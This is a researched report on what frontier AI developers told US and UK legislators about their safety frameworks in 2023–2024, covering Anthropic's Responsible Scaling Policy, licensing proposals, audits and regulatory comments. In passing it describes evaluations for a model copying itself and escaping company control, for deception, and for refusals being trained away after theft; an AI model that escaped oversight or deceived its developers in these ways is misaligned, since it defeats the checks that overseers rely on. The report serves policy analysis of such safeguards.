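# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told legislators about their own safety frameworks, 2023–2024

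## The safety frameworks and the forums in which companies spoke of them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2023 and 2024, all three advised legislators and regulators in the United States and Britain on how to govern such models. During those years, each also published its own safety framework, a written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. No law required these frameworks, and the companies could amend them and judged their own compliance.

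The frameworks matter to the history of AI legislation because the companies came to offer them as templates. In the introduction to a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic hoped that other firms would treat the policy as a prototype and that regulators might learn from it. Readers of the testimony therefore need to know which document a witness could have been describing. No such document existed at the time of the best-known hearings, in May and July 2023.

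### How a framework works: Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team also advised Anthropic on the drafting. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the need for such a policy by describing a carmaker whose new models might each turn out to have a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost, that nobody had designed. Such a carmaker would have to keep testing its cars and would want to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result.

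Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

ASL-1 covers models that plainly pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models show early signs of danger, such as giving information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' best models probably belonged there too. ASL-3 starts at a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if access to it would substantially raise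 the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy and sustain itself. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

When Anthropic trains a successor to Claude 2, its safety framework requires it to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as biological harm. The company must run them each time the model's "effective compute" grows fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing the model would have needed if training techniques had not improved, so it increases with better algorithms as well as with more chips.

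A model does not pass Anthropic's tests merely by refusing to answer, because someone who stole it could train the refusals away. Anthropic would class a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the threshold after further work costing less than 1% of the original training.

Anthropic also aimed for the tests to trigger early, when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them at one check could grow fourfold before the next, which would bring it to at most two-thirds of the dangerous level. This margin is sufficient only if the testers have estimated the dangerous level correctly, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

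Now the alarm trips. If the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and training continues. Containment at this level is mostly a matter of security. Criminal hackers, terrorists and industrial spies should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and a state should manage it only at significant expense. If the measures are not ready, training stops while staff work out how dangerous the model is. What happens next depends on what they find:

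- If the test was too cautious and no danger is near, Anthropic writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes.
- If the model really is close to the threshold, training waits until the company has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and its executives consider deleting them.

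Before release, the model must also undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully. World-class experts, in-house or external, must spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject without extracting help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. They test the product with its safeguards on, whereas the ASL-3 threshold concerns raw ability, so a model can be dangerous enough to count as ASL-3 and still be sold.

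Building on these steps, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the corresponding safety procedures. This promise made the policy known, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called it perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was that Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

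Anthropic kept enforcement of the policy internal. A Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. The board would approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with British government guidance and considered this reliance on internal enforcement a real gap. They praised the pause commitment and urged other companies to adopt it. But they found that, outside the emergency clause, Anthropic had not promised to tell any government when a model crossed a threshold, and they wanted outside bodies to verify individual test results from ASL-3 onwards.

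They also thought the thresholds were too high. In the survey they used, the maximum tolerable frequency of accidents that kill a thousand people or more ranges from one in ten thousand years to one in ten billion years. Anthropic tentatively set the ASL-4 threshold at the point where the risk from misuse of AI would equal the existing risk from other sources, which in biology may be about one catastrophe a century. The comparison is a little harsh, since Anthropic would already be applying ASL-3 safeguards below that threshold, but it shows how much latitude the company had left itself.

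### The first OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded risks separately instead of giving a model one overall level. OpenAI planned to score each model from "low" to "critical" on cybersecurity, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on persuasion and on autonomy, both with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards on, and develop further only those at "high" or below. The chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

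Google DeepMind (2024) followed on 17 May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework, which set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model triggered an early-warning test before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company aimed to implement the framework by early 2025 and had not yet matched particular safeguards to particular thresholds.

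Google DeepMind also left more to judgement. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that the response when a model reaches a test's threshold should take into account the balance of benefits and risks. The companies' testing intervals also differed, so a legislator who wanted to write "the industry's practice" into a statute would have had to choose between them. OpenAI planned new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to run them at every sixfold increase.

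All three companies have rewritten these texts since, Anthropic first, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024, and OpenAI in 2025.

### What a statement is worth in each forum

At a Senate hearing, a witness files a written statement, reads a short version aloud and answers questions. If the committee puts the witness under oath, a deliberate falsehood on a material point is perjury. A separate federal statute on false statements also covers unsworn witnesses in a committee's investigations and reviews. Both rules concern facts, so a chief executive runs a legal risk by knowingly misdescribing the company's tests, but not by recommending a new regulator and changing their mind a year later.

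After a hearing, senators send the witness written questions, known as questions for the record. The witness answers in writing, and the committee can print the exchange with the transcript. The false-statement statute can apply to these answers too. They tend to be more exact than live testimony because company lawyers have time to check them, though the lawyers can also use that time to word answers so that they avoid an awkward question.

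Executive agencies issue requests for comment, and anyone may reply. The agency here is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a branch of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on information policy. An agency proposing a binding rule must normally consider significant comments and explain its choices, but it has no such duty when it is only gathering views. Comments are unsworn and their policy recommendations bind nobody, but a knowing falsehood on a material point can be a crime.

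In the UK, a select committee of either House of Parliament issues a call for evidence, publishes written replies and questions some witnesses in person. Committees can put witnesses under oath but seldom do. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence. Knowingly misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament, but Parliament very rarely punishes contempt. After the committee reports, the government by convention replies, usually within two months, but does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

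A company letter on a bill has the least formal standing. The company writes to the bill's author, a committee or the governor without taking an oath, and the letter has no legal effect on the bill. Letters are still some of the best evidence of what a company wants, because they deal with actual clauses. The company has to say whether it accepts a particular test, date and penalty, which is harder than favouring "testing" in general at a hearing.

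Senators also used less formal channels. The Senate's December 2023 AI forum was a closed meeting rather than a hearing, and the letters senators sent to OpenAI in 2024 were requests, which a company may decline unless a committee issues a subpoena.

### Ways to make a company act

If a model trips Anthropic's biology test before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic stops because it promised to in the RSP. The proposals that companies and lawmakers discussed would each have added some outside pressure to keep that promise, though how much varied widely.

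Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models. An agency could refuse the licence, or withdraw it if a model triggered the test. This would delay everyone and require a great deal of trust in the agency's competence. Registration is much lighter. The developer must tell the government about certain models or training runs but does not need permission, so officials would know that a model existed, but registration alone would not let them stop it.

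Mandatory testing requires a developer to run certain evaluations. Its effect depends on the legal consequences of a bad result. If failure bars release, the rule is close to a licensing requirement, but if the company only has to publish the result, the rule relies on embarrassment and on how customers, investors and other regulators respond.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's claims or compliance. Here an auditor could establish whether Anthropic ran the biology test on time, reported it honestly and really stopped. But if auditors use the company's own framework as their standard, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. There was also a shortage of auditors. OpenAI promised independent audits of its scores, but added in one worked example that this assumed "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

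Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. No agency has to judge the science beforehand, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make a company careful. But courts normally act after the damage has happened, and the damages from a catastrophe, as Anthropic defined it, could exceed what any developer is able to pay. These limits are the case for pre-harm enforcement, which is the power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage occurs. The objection is that officials would then have to decide which precautions are inadequate, when all three companies admitted in their frameworks that the science of testing was immature.

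### The order of events

Companies made two sets of voluntary promises before or alongside the frameworks. One was the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, of 21 July 2023, in which seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to test systems before release, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on capabilities and limits. JD Supra, a legal news service, noted that the commitments were non-binding. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, those that referred to particular systems covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

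The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, again including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

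| Date | Event | Safety frameworks already public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | None |
| June 2023 | Companies send comments on AI accountability to the US Commerce Department | None |
| 21 July 2023 | White House announces the voluntary commitments | None |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic testifies to the same subcommittee | None |
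| **19 September 2023** | **Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy** | Anthropic's |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | House of Lords committee takes evidence on large language models and reports | None at the start; Anthropic's from 19 September, OpenAI's from 18 December |
| October to November 2023 | Companies publish safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit | Anthropic's |
| 6 December 2023 | Senate AI forum on risk | Anthropic's |
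| **18 December 2023** | **OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework (Beta)** | Anthropic's, OpenAI's |
| March 2024 | Companies send comments on open model weights to the US Commerce Department | Anthropic's, OpenAI's |
| **17 May 2024** | **Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework** | All three |
| 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments | All three |
| July to August 2024 | Companies write letters on California's bill SB 1047; senators question OpenAI about its safety practices | All three |
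| October 2024 | Anthropic revises its policy and argues for narrowly targeted regulation | All three |

Witnesses who described company practice from May to July 2023 could cite red teaming, system cards (documents published with models to report their tests, risks and safeguards) and, from 21 July, the White House promises. None could cite a published threshold at which a company would stop. Altman testified seven months before OpenAI had a framework, and Amodei eight weeks before Anthropic did.

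Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, but implementation was due only by early 2025. For the rest of 2024, the company could show legislators largely a plan, so the publication date makes it look somewhat further along than it was.

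## OpenAI's proposal for licences at the Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. He testified under oath beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of the AI industry.

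Many of the senators thought Congress had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake, so they were receptive to a company that asked for rules. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

### What Altman cited in place of a framework

OpenAI had no safety framework to cite, so Altman described its safety work on one model, GPT-4. Altman (2023) reported in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving the model before releasing it in March 2023. Outside experts had red-teamed it for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help spread weapons. OpenAI had used human feedback to train it to refuse harmful requests. By the company's own count, GPT-4 refused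 more than 99% of requests for content that its policies forbade.

That figure describes the model with its safeguards working. It gives little idea of what GPT-4 could do for someone who got round the refusals, which Anthropic later undertook to measure under the RSP. The closest test in Altman's statement was a "preliminary" evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that later advised Anthropic, ran the evaluation, but Altman did not give the result.

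Altman put more weight on gradual release. OpenAI let larger and larger groups use a new model, and it kept its most capable models on its own service, where it could watch for misuse and respond. He argued that no laboratory could foresee every abuse and that institutions needed time to adjust. Gradual release works well for harms that start small and show up early, such as spam or factual errors. It is much less reassuring about a single catastrophic misuse, because the company would learn of the danger only after the harm had occurred.

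Altman claimed more in his spoken testimony than in his written statement, which is the safer guide to what OpenAI did. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he told senators that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". The matching sentence in his written statement mentions only "feedback" from the experts, and he added there that OpenAI was still exploring further ways to have outsiders validate its models.

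Senator Christopher Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. Altman replied that a model had to meet "a bar of safety", and that OpenAI had spent part of the six months after it trained GPT-4 deciding what the standards for that model would be. A safety framework, by contrast, sets the standards before training.

After the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* but did not provide a list. He wrote that OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as a certain rate of refusals in one category of risk, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it believed to be safe enough. An internal safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones,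 but not models comparable to those already on the market, though these might still undergo some tests.

Kennedy had also asked for a list of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations, and Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which has about sixteen pages on evaluations and five on safeguards. A system card records what a company did with one model but does not commit the company to doing the same with the next.

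Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4. Altman answered that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He preferred audits, red teaming and safety standards to a pause of fixed length. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to pause, but he did not name a result that would make it stop.

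### The written request and the answer to Senator Kennedy

In his written testimony, Altman asked the government only to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, together with incentives for full compliance. The aim was to hold companies to a set of safety requirements, including testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. He wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write the detailed standards and update them as the technology changed. He also asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders, perhaps with some form of intergovernmental oversight.

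OpenAI's written request was for licensing or registration, so a law that required only registration would arguably have met it. Registration alone gives officials no power to stop a model. The request also did not mention a new agency.

Under questioning, the request hardened. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need licences too and said that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency to issue them. He also accepted that the agency should be able to withdraw a licence and so put a company out of business. Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms that they would impose as "queen or king for a day". The Senate Judiciary Committee record gives Altman's answer in three parts:

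- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the licence away and would ensure compliance with safety standards.
- The standards would consist of dangerous-capability evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from the company's control.
- Independent experts would audit whether the model met the thresholds, so that the public need not rely on the company or the agency alone.

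The licensing proposal called for enforcement before harm occurred, and it went beyond OpenAI's own practice. Altman wanted the law to require specific tests with a pass mark, but when Kennedy asked him for OpenAI's list of tests five weeks later, he could only describe a process of judgement.

Altman's June answers were milder. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, a position that OpenAI also put to the Commerce Department that month. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security and safeguards. He compared this with the licensing of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But when Kennedy and Durbin asked what legislation should contain, he mentioned neither a new agency nor independent audits, and he now left the risk assessment to the licensees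 themselves. He may have omitted the agency and audits only for brevity. Still, the agency that people remember from the hearing belonged to the most demanding version of his proposal, which he gave aloud when senators pressed him to be specific.

Altman told Durbin that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, was a precedent for international control of AI. In Hendrix's transcript, Altman argues that the United States had the leverage to start something similar, because advanced models depend on scarce chips and Washington has power over the companies involved. He says it could therefore set standards that other countries would need to work with.

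### Computing power or capability

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to try to define the models that a licensing law would cover. Altman replied that the easiest method would be to set a threshold of computing power used in training. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and an official can check the figure afterwards. But the threshold would go out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach the same ability, a model as dangerous as those at the threshold would need no licence until officials lowered it.

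Altman said that he would prefer capability thresholds. Congress would choose certain abilities, and any model that had them would need a licence. He thought this would be more accurate, because it targets the danger itself, but harder to do. He did not discuss the difficulty of timing. His written statement proposed licences for developing models as well as releasing them, but a regulator cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. It would have to forecast them, or else base training licences on computing power and test capabilities before release.

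Ossoff pressed Altman to name some capabilities. Altman preferred to reply later in writing but suggested two: helping to create novel biological agents, and persuading, manipulating or influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. The biological threshold resembles those the companies later wrote into their frameworks. The persuasion threshold is much less clear, because models of the day may already have met it. In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus tells the senators about a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed users' views, and Altman calls manipulation one of his areas of greatest concern.

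Yet Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Taken literally, his persuasion threshold might have required a licence for GPT-4 immediately. He was answering off the cuff, so it would be unfair to treat the example as a considered draft, but a legislator who relied on its wording would have had serious trouble setting the law's scope.

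### What Altman would exempt

In June, Altman again proposed licences only for future models likely to prove more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". He did not explain who would decide whether a model had been shown to be safe. If a company's own tests were enough, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence by citing its own system card.

Altman gave no definite list of other exemptions. At the hearing, he wanted start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers to work under "a different framework", but still with some rules, because he thought a smaller model could also cause great harm. In his June answers, he said two questions remained open: how to define the models that need a licence, and how to avoid placing an undue burden on smaller firms. It would remain unclear which companies the proposal covered until Congress settled both.

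Altman also told Durbin that liability law should divide responsibility among AI developers, the companies that build on their services, and users, according to the choices each controls. He said that clearly stating the permitted uses and building reasonable safeguards should count in a developer's favour, and that working around those safeguards should count against a user. He warned that overly restrictive liability rules could lead companies to censor their models heavily, but conceded that lax rules would let a company profit at society's expense.

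### The proposals from IBM and Gary Marcus

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects on the public, including bias. A lender would have to examine a model closely if it used the model to decide on loans, but not if it used the same model to write jokes.

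Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency, since existing regulators could already act in their own fields and she did not want to delay action on present harms. But she accepted that some tools might need a licence, and she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono's objection is harder to answer. She said the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell the uses apart. Her objection seems decisive for catastrophic misuse, since no terrorist will declare a high-risk use. But Montgomery's approach does cover a biased hiring tool, which would fall below any capability threshold of the kind Altman described.

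Marcus agreed with Altman about licences and an agency but would have applied them much sooner. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. Before releasing a product to, say, 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would review that case. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he also wanted funding for research on more trustworthy AI, and suggested that the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

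Marcus would have reviewed products according to their number of users, so his scheme would have covered the mass-market chatbots of 2023, while Altman's would not. The number of users is a sensible trigger for the harms Marcus mostly described, such as false medical advice and subtle manipulation, because they grow with the audience. Altman's capability threshold is better suited to the risk that a model could help a small group make a weapon, since the number of users is a poor guide to whether it could.

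### Whether licences protect incumbents

Hawley doubted that any agency would work, because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to oversee. He proposed instead giving people harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue OpenAI, though he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more.

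Hawley's distrust points to the best-known criticism of Altman's proposal, that licences would protect the leading companies. Applying for one takes lawyers, tests and security measures, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. The leading companies also know the most about the technology, so an agency will tend to borrow their tests and recruit their staff. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Marcus warned of a system that looked like action but did little except "keep out the little players". Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, added that without money and scientific expertise an agency would be no match for the companies' scientists.

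Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job, but offered to recommend qualified people and agreed to send more information about the tests. A company that suggests both the tests and the people to run them has a good deal of influence over its regulator, although Altman was only answering questions, and Congress has to find expertise somewhere.

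Altman had raised the risk to small firms before Marcus spoke. He told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He told Booker that only a few companies would have the resources to train frontier models anyway, and that a small number would be easier to watch. According to Hendrix, he called for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors. Smaller companies could still build products on OpenAI's models for little money, which he saw as a way to democratise the technology.

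This answer works for a company well below the threshold, which would need no licence, but it does much less for one that wants to overtake OpenAI. Such a company would have to cross the threshold, and it would also be the competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear. Building on OpenAI's models would not solve the problem, because the newcomer would then be OpenAI's customer. Booker was also unconvinced, and doubted that a technology controlled by so few companies could spread opportunity as Altman hoped.

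It is less clear how much a licence would add to the existing barriers. If training a leading model is already very expensive, the added cost of tests and paperwork may hardly matter. Delay is probably the greater danger, because an agency could hold up a challenger for months while incumbents kept selling models it had already approved.

### OpenAI's lobbying over the EU AI Act

On 20 June 2023, a month after the hearing, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported on documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They included a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022 about the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The draft reserved its strictest duties, such as human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself,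 though customers might put it to high-risk uses.

The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave developers of such models a shorter list of duties instead of treating the models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI was not solely responsible for this outcome, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines. Altman had told reporters in London in May that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

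Critics accused OpenAI of asking for regulation in public while weakening it in private. The charge is partly fair. Altman offered in Washington to accept undefined duties on models that OpenAI had not yet built, but the company resisted specific duties in Brussels on models it was already selling. The two positions do not completely contradict each other, because in both places OpenAI wanted to keep the strictest rules away from its existing products. Its argument in Brussels, that the danger lay in how a model was used rather than in the model itself, was close to Montgomery's.

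As he closed the May hearing, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules". Hendrix also recorded him as saying he sensed that these witnesses were genuinely willing to take part.

### Altman's testimony in 2025 and OpenAI's position in 2026

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. OpenAI had by then opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The committee's chair, Senator Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if the United States adopted a European-style system of prior government approval, and Altman called the idea "disastrous". He favoured a single, light-touch federal approach and thought it would be very hard for OpenAI to comply with fifty different sets of state rules. He still thought some policy was necessary but had become more afraid that it would go too far.

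A licence is a form of prior approval, so in 2025 Altman was opposing the main proposal in his answer to Kennedy. He gave a reason he had already raised in 2023 as a caveat to his case for licences, when he told Welch that one peril of an agency was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also could not easily argue that it was too early for licences, since he had proposed them for models more capable than GPT-4 and OpenAI had since released such models.

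Altman may have changed his position because he watched governments draft real laws and lost confidence in their ability to run a licensing system. Less generously, asking for licences in 2023 posed little risk to OpenAI, because Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law, and it earned the company considerable goodwill. His testimony is consistent with either explanation.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had also preferred national rules in 2025, but its emphasis then was on keeping regulation light. Mandatory rules need not involve licences. If companies had to test their models and publish the results, each could still decide for itself whether to release a model, whereas under the scheme that Altman outlined to Kennedy in 2023, it would have needed an agency's permission.

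## Comments to the US Commerce Department on AI accountability, June 2023

Within four weeks of Altman's Senate hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each sent written advice on AI accountability to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). None of them had a safety framework yet. OpenAI proposed licences for the most capable future models, and Google argued against a single AI regulator. Some of the rules Anthropic wanted would have worked much like licensing, though it did not ask for licences.

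### What NTIA asked

NTIA opened the consultation on 13 April 2023 and set a deadline of 12 June. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how companies could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, effective, ethical and safe. NTIA called this "assurance". The 34 questions covered audits, certification and licensing, the practices companies already followed, and what the government should fund. NTIA also asked how supposed accountability measures might hide risks instead of reducing them.

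The request covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, not just frontier models. One existing rule it cited was a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote mostly about general-purpose models, while Google wrote about AI in every industry that might use it. This difference in subject explains some of their disagreement.

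When the consultation closed, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments and compared the checks it was considering with financial audits, which give people a reason to trust a company's accounts. The comparison was a little optimistic, because financial auditors work from settled accounting rules, and in 2023 there was no agreement on what counted as a safe model or how to test for one.

According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), individuals sent about 1,250 of the comments and organisations about 175. Companies and trade associations sent roughly 48% of the organisations' comments, and non-profit advocacy groups 37%.

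### The practices OpenAI offered as accountability

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) described the company's existing practices of publishing system cards, red teaming, running automated tests and enforcing usage policies.

By June 2023, OpenAI had published two system cards, for GPT-4 and for the image generator DALL-E 2. It preferred to describe the whole system rather than the model alone, because the harm a model does also depends on who can use it, for what, and how that use is monitored. OpenAI thought outsiders could reasonably expect this information, but it did not ask for a law requiring companies to publish it.

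For red teaming, OpenAI used its own staff and gave early access to outside testers, mostly academics and industry professionals. It chose these testers and evaluated their findings itself. The automated tests let staff compare versions of a model. Existing tests measured, among other things, how readily a model produced erotic content, hateful content or content about self-harm.

OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses. The company used reviewers and software to look for misuse, and it could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules.

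These practices dealt mainly with how a product behaved in ordinary use. OpenAI discussed dangerous-capability evaluations separately, under the heading of open challenges. It wrote that it was still "exploring and building" them, though it already considered them an increasingly important building block for accountability. In June 2023 its test results were only "an input into decision-making", so OpenAI could still release a model that had done badly. Six months later, in the Preparedness Framework, it committed to using the results to determine which models it could release.

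### Licences for training, enforced through computing providers

OpenAI's licensing scheme was largely the one that Altman outlined to senators in writing ten days later. It covered only the most capable future foundation models, meaning models that learn from a large amount of data and can then do many different tasks. The company was tentative about the details, writing that the government "could" impose each part. In the order in which a developer would meet them, the parts were:

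1. Before a training run that it expects to produce a highly capable model, the developer discloses the run to the government and registers it.
2. If the model is likely to prove more capable than models already shown to be safe, the developer must obtain a licence to create it.
3. Before deployment, the licensee assesses the model's risks and adopts state-of-the-art security and safeguards.
4. Licensing requirements also apply at the level of the companies that provide computing power, to help the government enforce the rules on developers.

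Registration was meant to show officials what was coming, so they could design rules in time. OpenAI added that the government would have to keep this information secure. OpenAI did not say which test a model would have to pass or what would happen if the risk assessment went badly.

OpenAI wrote only one sentence about computing providers, calling licensing at their level "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". It did not explain whether providers would need their own licences or would only have to check their customers'. Either approach could work. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies. A cloud company that risked losing its own licence by serving an unlicensed customer would check the customer's licence before starting a large job. The government could then stop an unlicensed model before it was trained, and officials would have to monitor a handful of data-centre operators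 instead of every developer.

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, similarly recommended licensing requirements for foundation models and infrastructure providers, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

This approach has some obvious weaknesses. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not what the finished model will be able to do. It can therefore enforce a limit on computing power much more easily than the capability threshold Altman had told senators he preferred. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no outside supplier that could refuse it service. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would have been enforcing the rules on a company in which it had a large stake.

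In June 2026, CSO Online (2026) reported that OpenAI was proposing mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could deploy them.

### What OpenAI left open on audits

Altman had told senators in May that OpenAI engaged outside experts for "independent audits". In the filing, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it relied on both internal and external evaluations, and that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improved. Its discussion of independent assessment also included tests by a separate team within the same company, which a sceptic would probably not consider independent.

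The company then raised several problems without solving them. Somebody has to select auditors with enough knowledge and the right incentives, since an auditor paid by the developer may hope for repeat business. The auditors also need a standard to judge against, and OpenAI called the choice of standard "an open area of exploration". Finally, an audit describes a system on one date, but developers keep changing their systems. These were fair points in 2023, but OpenAI did not commit to an audit in the filing and was still "monitoring and considering" its own approach.

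### Anthropic's proposals on tests, thresholds and registration

In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), Anthropic started from the weakness of existing evaluations, which it called "an incomplete patchwork," and warned that many people outside AI laboratories thought the science was more mature than it was. Seven PhD students and a professor had spent six months building one set of questions on social bias, and other developers still had no working public version to run. Anthropic also conceded that if red-teamers failed to extract dangerous information from a model, others might still be able to.

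It therefore asked the government to pay for research into better evaluations, particularly for deception and the ability to act autonomously. In the near term, companies that deploy AI systems would have to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not publicly if that would expose confidential information. In the longer term, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could develop standards that companies would have to meet.

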